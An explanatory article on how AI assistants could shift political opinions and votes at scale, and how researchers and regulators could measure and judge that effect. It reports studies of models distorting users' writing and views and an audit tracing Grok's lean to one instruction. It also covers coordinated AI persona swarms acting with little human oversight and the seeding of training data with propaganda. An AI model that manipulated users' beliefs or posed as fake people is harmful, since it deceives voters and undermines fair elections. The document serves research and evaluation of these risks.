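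This growth depends on the AI system editing posts in every round. If it edited them only in the first round, the shift of 0.016 would shrink by a fifth in each later round, because people keep returning to their starting opinions. After ten more rounds, less than 0.002 would be left. In this model, a bias has to be constant to build up, because people don't amplify a single nudge by passing it around. An assistant that people use all year is therefore more worrying than a one-week campaign.

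The formula also assumes that everyone uses the AI system, that everyone is equally stubborn, and that nobody has more influence overall than anybody else, which rules out celebrities and newspapers. The formula also treats starting opinions as permanent. If people adopted their shifted opinions as their own, even a temporary bias could have a lasting effect.

Other researchers have tested the original Friedkin-Johnsen model in experiments with people, but stubbornness probably varies widely by topic. Kalla and Broockman's field experiments suggest that voters choosing between parties in a general election are very stubborn, so a bias toward one party might fade. A similar bias about a new policy that few people have thought about could grow.

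### Simulated networks and simulated people

Tsirtsis and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions in simulations. They used the real connections among about 81,000 Twitter users, had 60% of them post through the AI system, and based its effect on Gemma's actual edits. In the simulations of opinion on abortion, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-time bias.

That figure is the top of a range, and the researchers had to choose the users' opinions and stubbornness themselves. In the simple formula, a multiplier of 8.9 would require people to give their starting opinion only about a tenth of the weight. The simulated users also keep the same contacts throughout, whereas real users can unfollow people they disagree with. *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents* suggests that this matters, because AI agents split into opposing camps when they chose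 their own contacts, but one camp came to dominate in random or fixed networks.

Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, simulated the conversations as well. They ran 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements, with language models playing all the participants. In most of the discussions, participants consulted an AI assistant between rounds. The researchers measured how far each group's final average opinion, on a five-point scale, differed from that of a group without an assistant.

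An assistant told to be neutral changed the average view by 0.123 points in groups of like-minded people, compared with 0.069 in mixed groups. Like-minded people tended to push one another toward extreme views, and the neutral assistant counteracted this. An assistant can therefore change a group's views substantially without favouring either side, and the change may be an improvement.

An assistant told to disagree changed the average in mixed groups by 0.123 points, and by 0.211 points, about 70% more, if it also had a profile of the person it was talking to. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, personal information made conversations with real people only about 5% more persuasive. Simulated people may be more responsive to tailored arguments than real people are.

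Grisold and Schneider offer their results only as hypotheses to test. They count a difference in either direction as positive, so random variation alone would produce an average above zero. *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models* found that when two AI agents discuss a topic, they usually drift toward an opinion built into the model, often after a single round. A simulation can therefore appear to show social influence when the agents are only reverting to that opinion.

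Simulations can still reveal problems that testing one model at a time would miss. *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* describes an experiment in which pairs of AI agents earned a reward for choosing the same word. Whole populations sometimes settled on a word that a single agent was unlikely to pick.

### One instruction behind Grok's lean

A platform can also place an AI system between a finished post and its readers. X's "Explain this post" feature uses xAI's model Grok to add background to posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues audited it using 78 posts about abortion from 2016, 39 on each side. They gave Grok the instructions that X had published for the feature and asked for five explanations of each post, each containing three claims. Another model, GPT-5.4, classified the 1,170 claims as pro-choice, pro-life or neutral.

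When a post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported it and 10% opposed it. When a post was pro-life, most claims supported it and 4% opposed it. The researchers estimate that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with a 95% interval from 9 to 38 points.

This gap might exist only because the pro-life posts contained more claims that Grok could back up. To find the cause, the researchers removed X's four guidelines one at a time. One was to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary" ("based" is internet slang for being unapologetic about one's views). Including it widened the gap by about 20 points, and without it the remaining difference could have been due to chance.

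The instruction doesn't mention abortion, so its author may not have intended this effect. An evaluator who tested Grok without X's instructions would probably have missed it. The result also shows that instructions can override a lean that models share from training. Most models in the editing experiments moved posts on abortion toward support, while Grok's explanations leaned the other way. Gemma's lean on abortion also weakened, and eventually reversed, as the researchers gave it increasingly conservative instructions.

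The audit covered one topic and a small number of old posts. It measured what Grok wrote but not whether any reader changed their mind.

### Do people accept the edits?

A biased edit matters only if the writer publishes it. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) studied this early on in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, using GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Participants who saw suggestions from an assistant set to argue for one side argued for that side about twice as often as those who wrote alone.

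The participants' own opinions shifted too. Afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those without one. Most participants thought the suggestions were balanced. Even among those who disagreed with the assistant, only 30% noticed the slant, although the researchers had made it strong.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a follow-up with 2,582 people, again found that opinions moved toward the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't help. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests a reason: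 people who write with AI spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more on judging and developing the ones it offers.

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT without giving them a slant. In the main study, 1,501 people in the UK wrote paragraphs about political proposals. They then received an AI-written version of each paragraph and could edit it until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23% of these versions, and in 63% of cases they preferred the AI version to their own.

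Other participants then read the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written some of them. On 100-point scales, the AI versions made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. No two models significantly distorted the same measure in opposite directions.

That similarity differs from the shared lean in the editing experiments because here the models made people on both sides sound more extreme. In an evenly divided population, the two effects could cancel in the average while leading each side to think the other was further away than it was. The simple formula can't represent this because it assumes the AI system pulls everyone toward the same point.

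Röttger and colleagues also measured how the paragraphs affected readers. Among 7,996 new participants, AI-written paragraphs shifted opinions by 1.4 points more than paragraphs that people had written alone. The advantage was 2.9 points for paragraphs in which AI had greatly changed how the writer came across, and close to zero where it had changed little. This is good evidence that a distortion can reach a second person. But the readers didn't write posts of their own, so the study can't show whether the effect grows or fades as it spreads further.

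The distortion was also hard to remove. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position made no significant difference. The researchers then generated several drafts and picked the one they predicted would distort the writer's position least, which cut the increase in extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4. However, the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI version also fell, from 59% to 49%, so a developer who used this method would have a less popular product.

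*When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026) reports that manipulation spreads between people, but its evidence is weaker. The researchers showed 120 participants manipulative and neutral AI responses, then had them read and comment on excerpts from earlier participants' explanations of their decisions. They concluded that social connections increased the spread of manipulation by 23%. That figure comes from the weights in a fitted model of influence, not from comparing people randomly assigned to read the excerpts with people who were not. Reading a stranger's explanation once is also very different from hearing a friend's opinion for months.

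### Coordinated AI personas

In all these studies of writing, the posts come from real people. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in *Science*, considers what could happen if many of the people in a network were fake. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities, work toward a shared goal while varying what they say, and adapt to people's reactions with little human oversight.

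Their main concern is false consensus. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, so a thousand accounts run by one operator can influence them far more than the operator could alone. In terms of the Friedkin-Johnsen model, the operator gives people new contacts who never change their minds. These accounts also make collective judgement less reliable, for the same reason that a shared assistant worsened the residents' average estimate of the bridge's cost.

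Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend on how platforms, governments and users respond. Their own historical example gives reason to doubt that the harms will occur. When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake accounts on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that AI could remove the limits on cost and speed that human operators faced. But more fake accounts would still need to reach people beyond the small group that already sees such content.

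The article recommends that platforms look for accounts whose activity is too coordinated to be independent. This might expose a swarm, but it wouldn't help with the voters' assistant, whose users are real people posting what they believe. Their posts may resemble one another only because the same model edited them, and a detector sensitive enough to flag them would produce many false positives.

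A swarm could also spread its message through ordinary AI assistants. Schroeder and colleagues describe a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda that copies articles across hundreds of websites with few human visitors, apparently so that AI developers will collect them as training data. If enough of this text got past the developers' filters, people would encounter its slant in assistants' everyday answers and pass it on, so the operators wouldn't need anyone to follow their accounts.

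## Measuring an effect on a whole population

Nobody has measured how months of ordinary answers affect votes, so the estimates for the voters' assistant ranged from about 27 votes to 165,000. Researchers could measure the effect by randomly deciding who gets the assistant, but chance differences between users and non-users would hide a shift of 0.2 percentage points unless both groups were very large.

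### How many people a study needs

Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect, which they call the *significance level*. They also accept a 20% chance of missing an effect of the size they are looking for. A study that would detect such an effect 80% of the time has 80% *statistical power*. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone supports a party, the number of people needed in each of two equal groups is

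n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*².

Here *p* is the share of people who support the party and *d* is the effect, both written as fractions. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% significance level and the 80% power. If about half of voters support the party, an effect of 5 percentage points requires

7.85 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,570 people per group.

| Effect (percentage points) | People needed in each group |
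|---|---|
| 5 | 1,570 |
| 2 | 9,800 |
| 1 | 39,000 |
| 0.5 | 157,000 |
| 0.2 | 980,000 |

Because the formula squares the effect, one that is 25 times smaller takes 625 times as many people to detect.

Suppose an evaluator tests the voters' assistant on two groups of 1,570 people. The assistant's true effect is 0.2 percentage points, or 40,000 votes among 20 million users, but the study's margin of error is ±3.5 points, or 700,000 votes. The chance of a statistically significant result is 5.1%, compared with 5% if the assistant had no effect. The study will therefore probably find no significant effect, whether or not the assistant moves 40,000 votes.

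A statistically significant result would also be misleading, because the estimate would be at least 17 times the size of the true effect and would favour the wrong party more than a third of the time.

To show that an assistant is harmless, a developer can decide in advance how large an effect would matter, then test whether the data rule out an effect that large. Simply failing to find an effect is not enough. Ruling out an effect of 0.2 points in either direction takes slightly more than a million people per group, even if the true effect is zero.

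A study needs fewer participants if it uses information collected about them beforehand. If their earlier answers explained three-quarters of the variation in how they vote, the study would need only a quarter as many, or about 245,000 per group.

### Combining small survey experiments

Researchers can also reach large numbers by pooling many small studies. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns had run through the company Swayable in 2018 and 2020. More than 500,000 people watched either a campaign advertisement, of which there were 617, or an unrelated video, such as one about texting while driving, and then rated how likely they were to vote for a candidate.

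In the tests for the 2020 presidential election, about 700 people saw each advertisement. With two groups of that size, the margin of error for a yes-or-no outcome is about 5 percentage points, far too wide to measure a typical advertisement's effect. Pooling nearly 300 advertisements gave an average effect of 0.85 points on a 100-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.69 to 1.00. At that precision, an average effect of 0.2 points would probably have been detectable.

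Pooling can also show how much the advertisements differ in their true effects. Estimates vary partly because of chance, and researchers can calculate how much variation chance should produce. If the estimates had a standard deviation of 2.5 points and chance alone would produce 2.4, the true effects would have a standard deviation of √(2.5² − 2.4²) = 0.7 points. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* reports actual figures of 0.3 points for the 2020 presidential advertisements and 1.4 for those from 2018. An evaluator could use the same method to detect that an assistant leans left on some issues and right on others, because its true effects would vary across issues even though their average might be zero.

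The archive included every relevant experiment, so campaigns couldn't hide disappointing results. But pooling removes only random error, not errors the experiments share. In these experiments, all participants had to watch the advertisement and answered questions immediately afterwards. The errata give a rough factor of 100 for converting the effect in a survey to the effect of one television advertisement in ordinary life. If the right factor were 200, the real effect would be half as large, however many surveys researchers pooled.

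Missing answers can create another shared error. In 2018, people who had seen the unrelated video were more likely to answer "no opinion", perhaps because they didn't know the candidates. Leaving out people who gave that answer could distort the average effect, though probably not the comparison between advertisements.

### Experiments on a whole platform

A platform can test a message on real users and measure what they do offline. The best-known example is the Facebook turnout experiment by Bond and colleagues, which included 61 million people but had only about a 22% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 percentage points.

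Facebook showed the message to 99% of users and kept only 1% as a control group. The researchers could find only about a tenth of users in the voting records. If the match rate was similar in every group, they had turnout data for roughly 63,000 people who saw no message. The estimated effect of 0.39 points therefore had a margin of error of about 0.33. Splitting the 6.3 million matched users evenly would have let them detect an effect of about 0.11 points.

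The experiment also can't show that the message without friends' photographs had no effect. The message's estimated effect was zero, but the margin of error was about 0.55 points, so it could have raised turnout by more than the 0.2 points in the voters' example.

The size of the effect also depended on which outcome was measured. Adding photographs to the plain message raised the share of users who clicked the "I Voted" button by 2.08 percentage points, but raised actual turnout by only 0.39. A company that counted clicks because they were easy to record would have overestimated the effect on voting about fivefold.

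*Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports a repeat of the experiment during the 2012 presidential election. It again found a significant increase in voting, so the original result is less likely to have been a fluke. But neither experiment could show whether people switched parties, because American voting records list who voted, not whom they voted for. The 40,000 switched votes in the example would leave turnout unchanged, so this method would miss them.

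### Trials of a whole campaign

One pollster said that running a field experiment on one extra leaflet or advertisement is like judging whether potato chips are unhealthy by giving people a single chip. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, tested the whole eight-month campaign mentioned earlier. Acronym, a left-leaning organisation, spent $8.9 million on advertisements against Donald Trump in five closely contested states, but withheld them from a random group of the voters it was targeting. The researchers compared the turnout of 1.7 million voters assigned to the campaign with that of 288,000 who were left out.

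The campaign changed overall turnout by an estimated −0.06 points, with a standard error of 0.12. The researchers could rule out an average effect larger than a third of a point in either direction. Even so, a study of this precision would detect a true effect of 0.2 points only about 39% of the time.

The effect also appeared to differ by political leaning. Turnout rose by an estimated 0.4 points among people who leaned toward Joe Biden and fell by an estimated 0.3 points among those who leaned toward Trump. Neither estimate is clearly different from zero on its own, but the 0.7-point gap between them is just large enough to be statistically significant. The gap deserves some caution because the researchers had planned to compare voters by party registration, but this was missing for 72% of them, so they used a predicted score of support for Trump instead.

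Not everyone assigned to a campaign sees it. *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* gives a match rate of 60% between the eligible voters and the advertising audience. If the other 40% saw nothing, a 0.2-point effect on those who saw the advertisements would appear as 0.12 points across everyone assigned to the campaign. Detecting that smaller effect would take about 2.8 times as many people as detecting a 0.2-point effect.

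Acronym could not observe which candidate people voted for, so the trial can't show whether Trump supporters who stayed home had changed their minds about him or only lost enthusiasm. Researchers could survey them, but surveying two million people is expensive, and those who reply may differ from those who don't.

### Paying people to stay away

Researchers who don't control a platform can pay people to stop using it. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues did this before the 2020 American election, in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election: A deactivation experiment* (2024). They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and randomly chose some of them to deactivate their accounts for six weeks. Leaving either platform reduced political participation, mainly online, but had almost no effect on turnout or on how divided people were over issues. Leaving Facebook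 may have slightly reduced support for Trump, though this result did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

This method measures a platform's total effect, including influences nobody thought to test. Researchers can also ask people about their votes. But a study that split 19,857 people evenly between two groups could reliably detect an effect on a yes-or-no outcome only if it were about 2 percentage points or larger, unless researchers used participants' earlier answers to make the estimate more precise.

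An experiment in which some people give up Facebook can't show what would happen if everyone left, because the participants still live among friends who use it. People paid to give up the voters' assistant might switch to a rival with the same lean, and researchers then couldn't learn anything about the effect of that shared lean from their votes.

### Comparing places before and after a launch

When a product reaches some places before others, researchers can compare how election results change in the two groups. Suppose support for a party rises from 48.0% to 48.9% in towns that get an assistant early, and from 47.0% to 47.7% in towns that don't have it yet. The early towns gained 0.9 points and the others 0.7. If support would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the assistant, the assistant added 0.2 points.

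*The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) used this approach. Between 1996 and 2000, cable companies in about 20% of American towns began offering the conservative channel Fox News. Using election results from 9,256 towns, the paper estimated that the channel's arrival raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. Official results count every vote, so the study didn't need to survey voters.

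The weakness is that cable companies decided which towns got the channel, so the towns weren't chosen at random. DellaVigna and Kaplan tried to account for differences between the towns, but the ones that got the channel might still have been moving toward the Republicans for other reasons. A developer could avoid this problem by launching in different places in a random order.

Even when the launch order is random, an effect that keeps growing after launch can bias the estimate. Support in the early places will still be rising when later places get the product, so researchers who use the early places as a comparison group will underestimate the later effect. They should compare each new group only with places still waiting for the product.

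### When users influence the control group

Most of these methods assume there is no *interference*, meaning that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else. Suppose the voters' assistant raises support by 0.2 points among the people who use it, and would add another 0.3 points through their friends if everyone used it. A full launch would then raise support by 0.5 points.

Suppose a developer gives the assistant to a random half of voters. Both groups have about the same share of friends who use it, so friends add roughly 0.15 points to support in each group. Support rises by 0.35 points among users and 0.15 among non-users. The difference is 0.2 points, so the experiment misses the other 0.3.

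Bond and colleagues tried to measure this indirect effect by comparing the friends of people who saw the Facebook message with the friends of people who saw nothing. Because people were chosen at random to see the message, the tendency of friends to resemble one another couldn't explain a difference in voting. The researchers estimated that each close friend who saw the message raised a person's chance of voting by 0.224 percentage points.

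That estimate is the basis for the figure of 280,000 extra votes among friends, but it is less certain than the experiment's size suggests. Chance alone would usually produce figures between about −0.18 and 0.17 points, and the estimate lies only slightly outside that range. The researchers counted the fifth of friendships with the most interaction on Facebook as close, a cutoff they describe as arbitrary.

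A more direct solution is to randomise whole communities. Evaluators could give the assistant to everyone in one town and no one in another. If people's friends mostly live in the same town as them, the difference between the towns will include most of the indirect effect. Evaluators could also use official election results, which would show switched votes as well as changes in turnout.

The cost is that neighbours tend to vote alike, so a thousand people from one town provide less information than a thousand people from a thousand towns. The *design effect* is the factor by which the sample must grow:

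1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of people in each community and *ρ* measures how similar they are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers) to 1 (identical). With 1,000 voters in each town and *ρ* at 0.01, it is

1 + 999 × 0.01 ≈ 11.

To detect 0.2 points, each group would then need 11 times 980,000 people, or about 10.8 million. That would take almost 10,800 towns per group and more people in total than the assistant has users. Larger towns would hardly help, because with *ρ* at 0.01 each group needs at least 9,800 communities, however many people live in each. The United States has only about 3,100 counties.

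Such an experiment is more feasible if indirect effects are large. One that captured the total effect of 0.5 points would need about 1,700 towns per group. Using earlier election results could reduce that number further, because they explain much of the difference between towns. But people have friends in other towns and read the same national websites, so no set of towns is completely isolated.

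### Keeping some users off a feature

AI developers can adapt most of these designs. A *holdout* is a randomly chosen set of users who don't get a feature, so that the developer can measure its effect. A developer with 20 million users doesn't need to split them into two equal groups. If it knew how everyone had voted, it could detect an effect of 0.2 percentage points by comparing a holdout of about 500,000 people, or 2.5% of users, with the rest.

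A developer can see what users type but not how they vote, so it has to rely on surveys. If 5% of users answer, a holdout of 500,000 users will provide only 25,000 answers, enough to reliably detect effects of about 0.9 percentage points or more. Even holding out half of all users wouldn't be enough, since 500,000 answers from each group would reliably detect only effects of about 0.28 points or more. The results could also be biased if the assistant makes people more willing to answer surveys.

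The developer must also decide how much of the assistant to withhold from the holdout group. Users who lose the whole assistant will look for answers elsewhere, while users who lose only its memory of earlier conversations will still see most of its slant.

Randomising which model people get is less disruptive. One group could get the current model and the other a version whose political lean the developer has tried to correct. Comparing the groups' opinions would show whether the correction matters, which the developer needs to know before releasing it. But if both versions share a lean, both groups' opinions will shift in the same direction and the comparison will miss it. Adding a small group that gets neither version would help to reveal this shift.

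The groups should also stay separate for months, in case the effect builds up or fades. If people share AI answers with friends who have the other version, the difference between the groups will again leave out part of the total effect.

### Linking surveys to use

With users' permission, researchers can match survey answers to records of how people use an assistant. This would let them measure the share of users who ask about politics, which was one of the largest guesses in the earlier estimates. It could also show how many political answers each person receives.

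Measuring influence with these records is much harder. Petrova (2026), in *Digital voter suppression ads tied to lower election turnout*, reports research finding that people who saw undisclosed advertisements discouraging voting in 2016 were less likely to vote than people who hadn't seen them. But the advertisers had targeted particular groups, whose members might have voted less anyway. People who ask an assistant about politics probably differ from other users too.

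Randomly encouraging some people to use the assistant would help measure its effect. Suppose a developer offers a free subscription to a random half of a sample, and the offer leads an extra 10% of that half to use the assistant for politics. If support for a party then differs between the halves by 0.05 percentage points, the average effect on those extra users is 0.05 ÷ 0.10 = 0.5 points, provided the offer has no other effect on votes. But detecting a difference of 0.05 points would take almost 16 million people in each half.

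*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulated people could replace all these real ones. It recorded people's opinions after every message from an AI persuader. About half of the people hardly moved, while the rest shifted a lot early on and then drifted partly back. Ordinary language models playing participants did not reproduce this behaviour. A language model judge gave them about 64 out of 100 for resemblance to humans, compared with 80 for real people and 81 for a simulator with an explicit model of related beliefs.

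Even the better simulator can't show whether an assistant moves votes by 0.2 points. Moore and colleagues had data from only 255 conversations with real people, far too few to check the simulator's accuracy to a fraction of a point. If simulated voters are systematically one point too easy to persuade, simulating a million of them will reduce the random error but leave the estimate one point too high.

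### Reading the conversation logs

Developers already hold records of millions of conversations, which they can study without running an experiment. Sharma and colleagues studied Claude conversations in this way. They first used a small model to discard clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions, and wrote summaries that left out personal details.

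Ratings of moderate or severe potential were most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, and rare in software development, at under 1%. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user who sent a message Claude had drafted and then regretted it. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that users had adopted or acted on distorted beliefs, and in 0.018% they found signs of regretted or inauthentic actions. They think the true rates are probably higher, because people may never return to tell Claude what happened.

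With 1.5 million conversations, sampling error is tiny, but classification errors may not be, and adding more conversations wouldn't correct them. The larger model's ratings were within one severity level of human ratings more than 95% of the time. But for very rare events, even a good classifier can produce many false positives. If it wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, it would produce about 750 false cases in this sample, compared with the roughly 1,140 conversations the study rated severe for distorted beliefs.

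User ratings can't replace a measurement of the effect. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a larger share of positive ratings than average. The share of such conversations in this set also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, around the time Anthropic released new models. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the new models caused the increase, because the users who gave ratings, or what they were willing to discuss, may have changed too. Keeping a random group of users on the older model would have helped separate these explanations.

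Logs are also poorly suited to finding slow political influence. The researchers rated each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow a user whose opinions shifted slightly over a hundred ordinary answers. They also studied only one company's assistant and had no record of how anyone voted. For the voters' assistant, logs would be most useful for finding the questions people really ask. Evaluators could put those questions to several models, measure the political lean of the answers, and then test in an experiment whether that lean changes anyone's mind.

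### Consent and control of the data

The largest experiments have often involved people who didn't know about them. National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook* notes that users in the turnout experiment took part unwittingly. Asking for consent would have been fairer, but it can bias the results. People who agree to a study of political influence may be unusually interested in politics, and may read an assistant's answers more carefully once they know the study's purpose.

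An experiment on votes can also cause the harm it measures. If a developer gave a slanted assistant to a random 10 million people who would otherwise have used a balanced one, the experiment would switch about 20,000 votes. An experiment that corrects a suspected lean for some users is easier to justify, because nobody gets worse answers than before. The developer still needs a reason to delay the correction for everyone else. Real uncertainty about whether the correction works could justify a delay, but only for a limited time. A developer could ask users in advance whether they accept such experiments, let them leave at any time, and explain the study afterwards.

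Outside researchers usually depend on whoever holds the data. Swayable agreed to let Hewitt and colleagues publish whatever they concluded from its complete archive, with information identifying respondents removed. But the company had not kept records of everyone who dropped out, so for most experiments the researchers couldn't check directly whether an advertisement had made people leave the survey. A good agreement therefore has to specify, before an experiment begins, what the company will record as well as what researchers may publish.

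Conversation logs are more sensitive than survey answers because people discuss their health, families and crimes in them. Sharma and colleagues published their instructions for classifying conversations, so other companies can repeat the analysis on their own logs. This protects users' privacy better than releasing the conversations would, but outsiders still can't check the original ratings. An independent team could check them inside the company's systems and publish only totals, with the right to report unfavourable results.

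### Judging the direction of influence

Even a perfect measurement of 40,000 switched votes would not show whether the assistant had misled people or informed them. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes telling the difference by comparing an AI model's influence with that of a *deliberative poll*, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions competing experts. If talking to a model shifts people's opinions in the same direction as the poll does, that is some evidence that the model's influence is healthy.

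The benchmark uses 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals include a wealth tax, faster growth of solar power and ranked-choice voting, though more than half concern how chatbots should behave. The researchers asked 4,088 Americans for their opinions, then had three-quarters of the participants discuss one of 12 topics with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The others talked to a model about travel. Unlike most persuasion experiments, this one gave the models no side to argue for, so it came closer to ordinary use.

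Across the proposals, the average shifts after conversations with AI were positively associated with those in the deliberative polls. The association was statistically significant for both political questions and questions about chatbots. It was not significant among people who had discussed travel, which suggests that the content of the conversations mattered. However, the travel group was only a third as large, so its results were noisier, which weakens the comparison.

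The researchers also found no significant overall differences between the six models' effects on opinion. This fits other evidence that models share political leans, but only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, far too few to detect a small difference.

Agreement with deliberation is a useful standard because people who disagree about a wealth tax may still agree that a balanced discussion is a fair way to form an opinion about it. If the voters' assistant changed people's opinions only by explaining a tax plan they had misunderstood, a deliberative poll would probably move them in the same direction, so the benchmark would not count the shift against the assistant.

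But a model can match the pattern and still be slanted. The invented figures below show shifts on a 0-to-10 scale for four proposals that the same party supports.

| Proposal | Shift after deliberation | Shift after talking to the model |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| B | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| C | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| D | −0.6 | −0.3 |

The correlation between the two columns is perfect, yet the model moves people 0.3 points further toward the party on every proposal. On proposal C, it reverses the effect of deliberation. Evaluators should therefore report the average gap between the columns as well as the correlation. They also need to read the conversations, because a model could produce the right shift with false claims.

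The real results also differed from deliberation in how divided people were afterwards. In the deliberative polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points on the 10-point scale. After conversations with AI, it didn't narrow detectably. Deliberation had also brought individual opinions closer together, whereas after the AI conversations they were slightly more spread out, though the increase was not clearly larger than in the travel group. The researchers suggest that models may tell users what they want to hear more often than political opponents would, but they did not test this explanation.

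Deliberative polls are not a neutral source of correct answers either. Experts choose the reading material, and new facts can make an old poll a poor guide. For that reason, the researchers left out immigration, one of the subjects on which political slant would matter most. A model might also have better information than the poll's participants had. The researchers therefore recommend investigating each large disagreement with the polls rather than training models to match them.

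Evaluators could use *DeliberationBench* to check how the voters' assistant affects opinions on taxes or energy. But it includes no questions about parties or candidates, so it provides no standard for how many of the 40,000 people should have switched parties.

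## What laws and developers' tests count as harm

Suppose a large enough study showed that the voters' assistant had switched 40,000 votes. Whether the developer would then have to act depends on what the law and the company's own rules count as harm. Suppose also that all 20 million users live in the European Union, which has the most detailed rules on the subject.

### The EU's ban on manipulation

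The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, prohibits a short list of practices. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". To fall under the ban, the techniques must distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. That decision must also cause, or be likely to cause, "significant harm" to the person who made it, someone else or a group. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

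The European Commission, the EU's executive, published its reading of this article in February 2025 as *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*. The Commission says that a technique must have a substantial impact on behaviour. On significant harm, it adds that "the individual effects should be always material and significant in each case". Taken literally, this rules out aggregate harm, whose effect on a typical member of the population is by definition negligible.

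Other passages support a broader reading. Whether harm is significant depends partly on the number of people harmed and the cumulative effect of many actions, and authorities should consider indirect and systemic effects as well as immediate ones. The manipulation does not have to be intentional, since a system can pick up manipulative techniques from its training data. There is also no need to prove that behaviour has already changed, as long as a change is likely.

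Someone could combine these points to argue that Article 5 bans the voters' assistant. Suppose the assistant frightened its users with false stories about one party, 40,000 of them voted differently, and the new government repealed the limit on rent increases. Renters who had never used the assistant would then have suffered financial harm, and the ban could still apply because the people harmed don't have to be the people manipulated.

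This argument is plausible for false stories but not for a slight lean in truthful answers. Scale can make the harm more serious, but the technique must still appreciably impair people's ability to decide. Authorities apply that requirement to a group by asking how the technique would affect an average member. A frightening falsehood might impair the average reader's judgement even if few readers change their vote, but one favourable adjective wouldn't, however many people read it.

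The type of harm could be another obstacle. The European Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm as the main types, and mentions harm to society as something that may accompany them. An unfair election that caused no measurable harm to anyone might therefore fall outside the ban. The Commission also wants authorities to read the ban narrowly because the fines are so high. However, its announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), describes the guidelines as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

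Article 5 protects accurate advice. The Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims, gives relevant and accurate information, and helps people evaluate it. Article 5 also allows some covert influence. In one of the Commission's examples, the ban doesn't apply to a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. Anyone who thinks manipulation wrongs people even when it helps them would find this too lenient.

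### Duties to look for wider risks

Other EU rules require companies to look for harm to society but don't ban anything. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act identifies mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. Developers must evaluate these models and assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act's definition of these risks includes foreseeable negative effects on "the society as a whole" that can spread at scale, so it doesn't require an identifiable victim.

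But the risk must also be specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities", and a political lean requires no unusual capability. Gemma 3 12B, a small model, shifted the opinions in users' posts in the editing experiments. The definition therefore fits an exceptionally persuasive model better than an ordinary one with a political lean and millions of users.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet these duties. Signatories agree to always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. The Code describes harmful manipulation as "strategic distortion" of beliefs or behaviour that targets "large populations" or high-stakes decision-makers. This makes the size of the audience part of the risk. However, "strategic" suggests that someone is steering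 the model toward a goal, so the description may again exclude an accidental lean.

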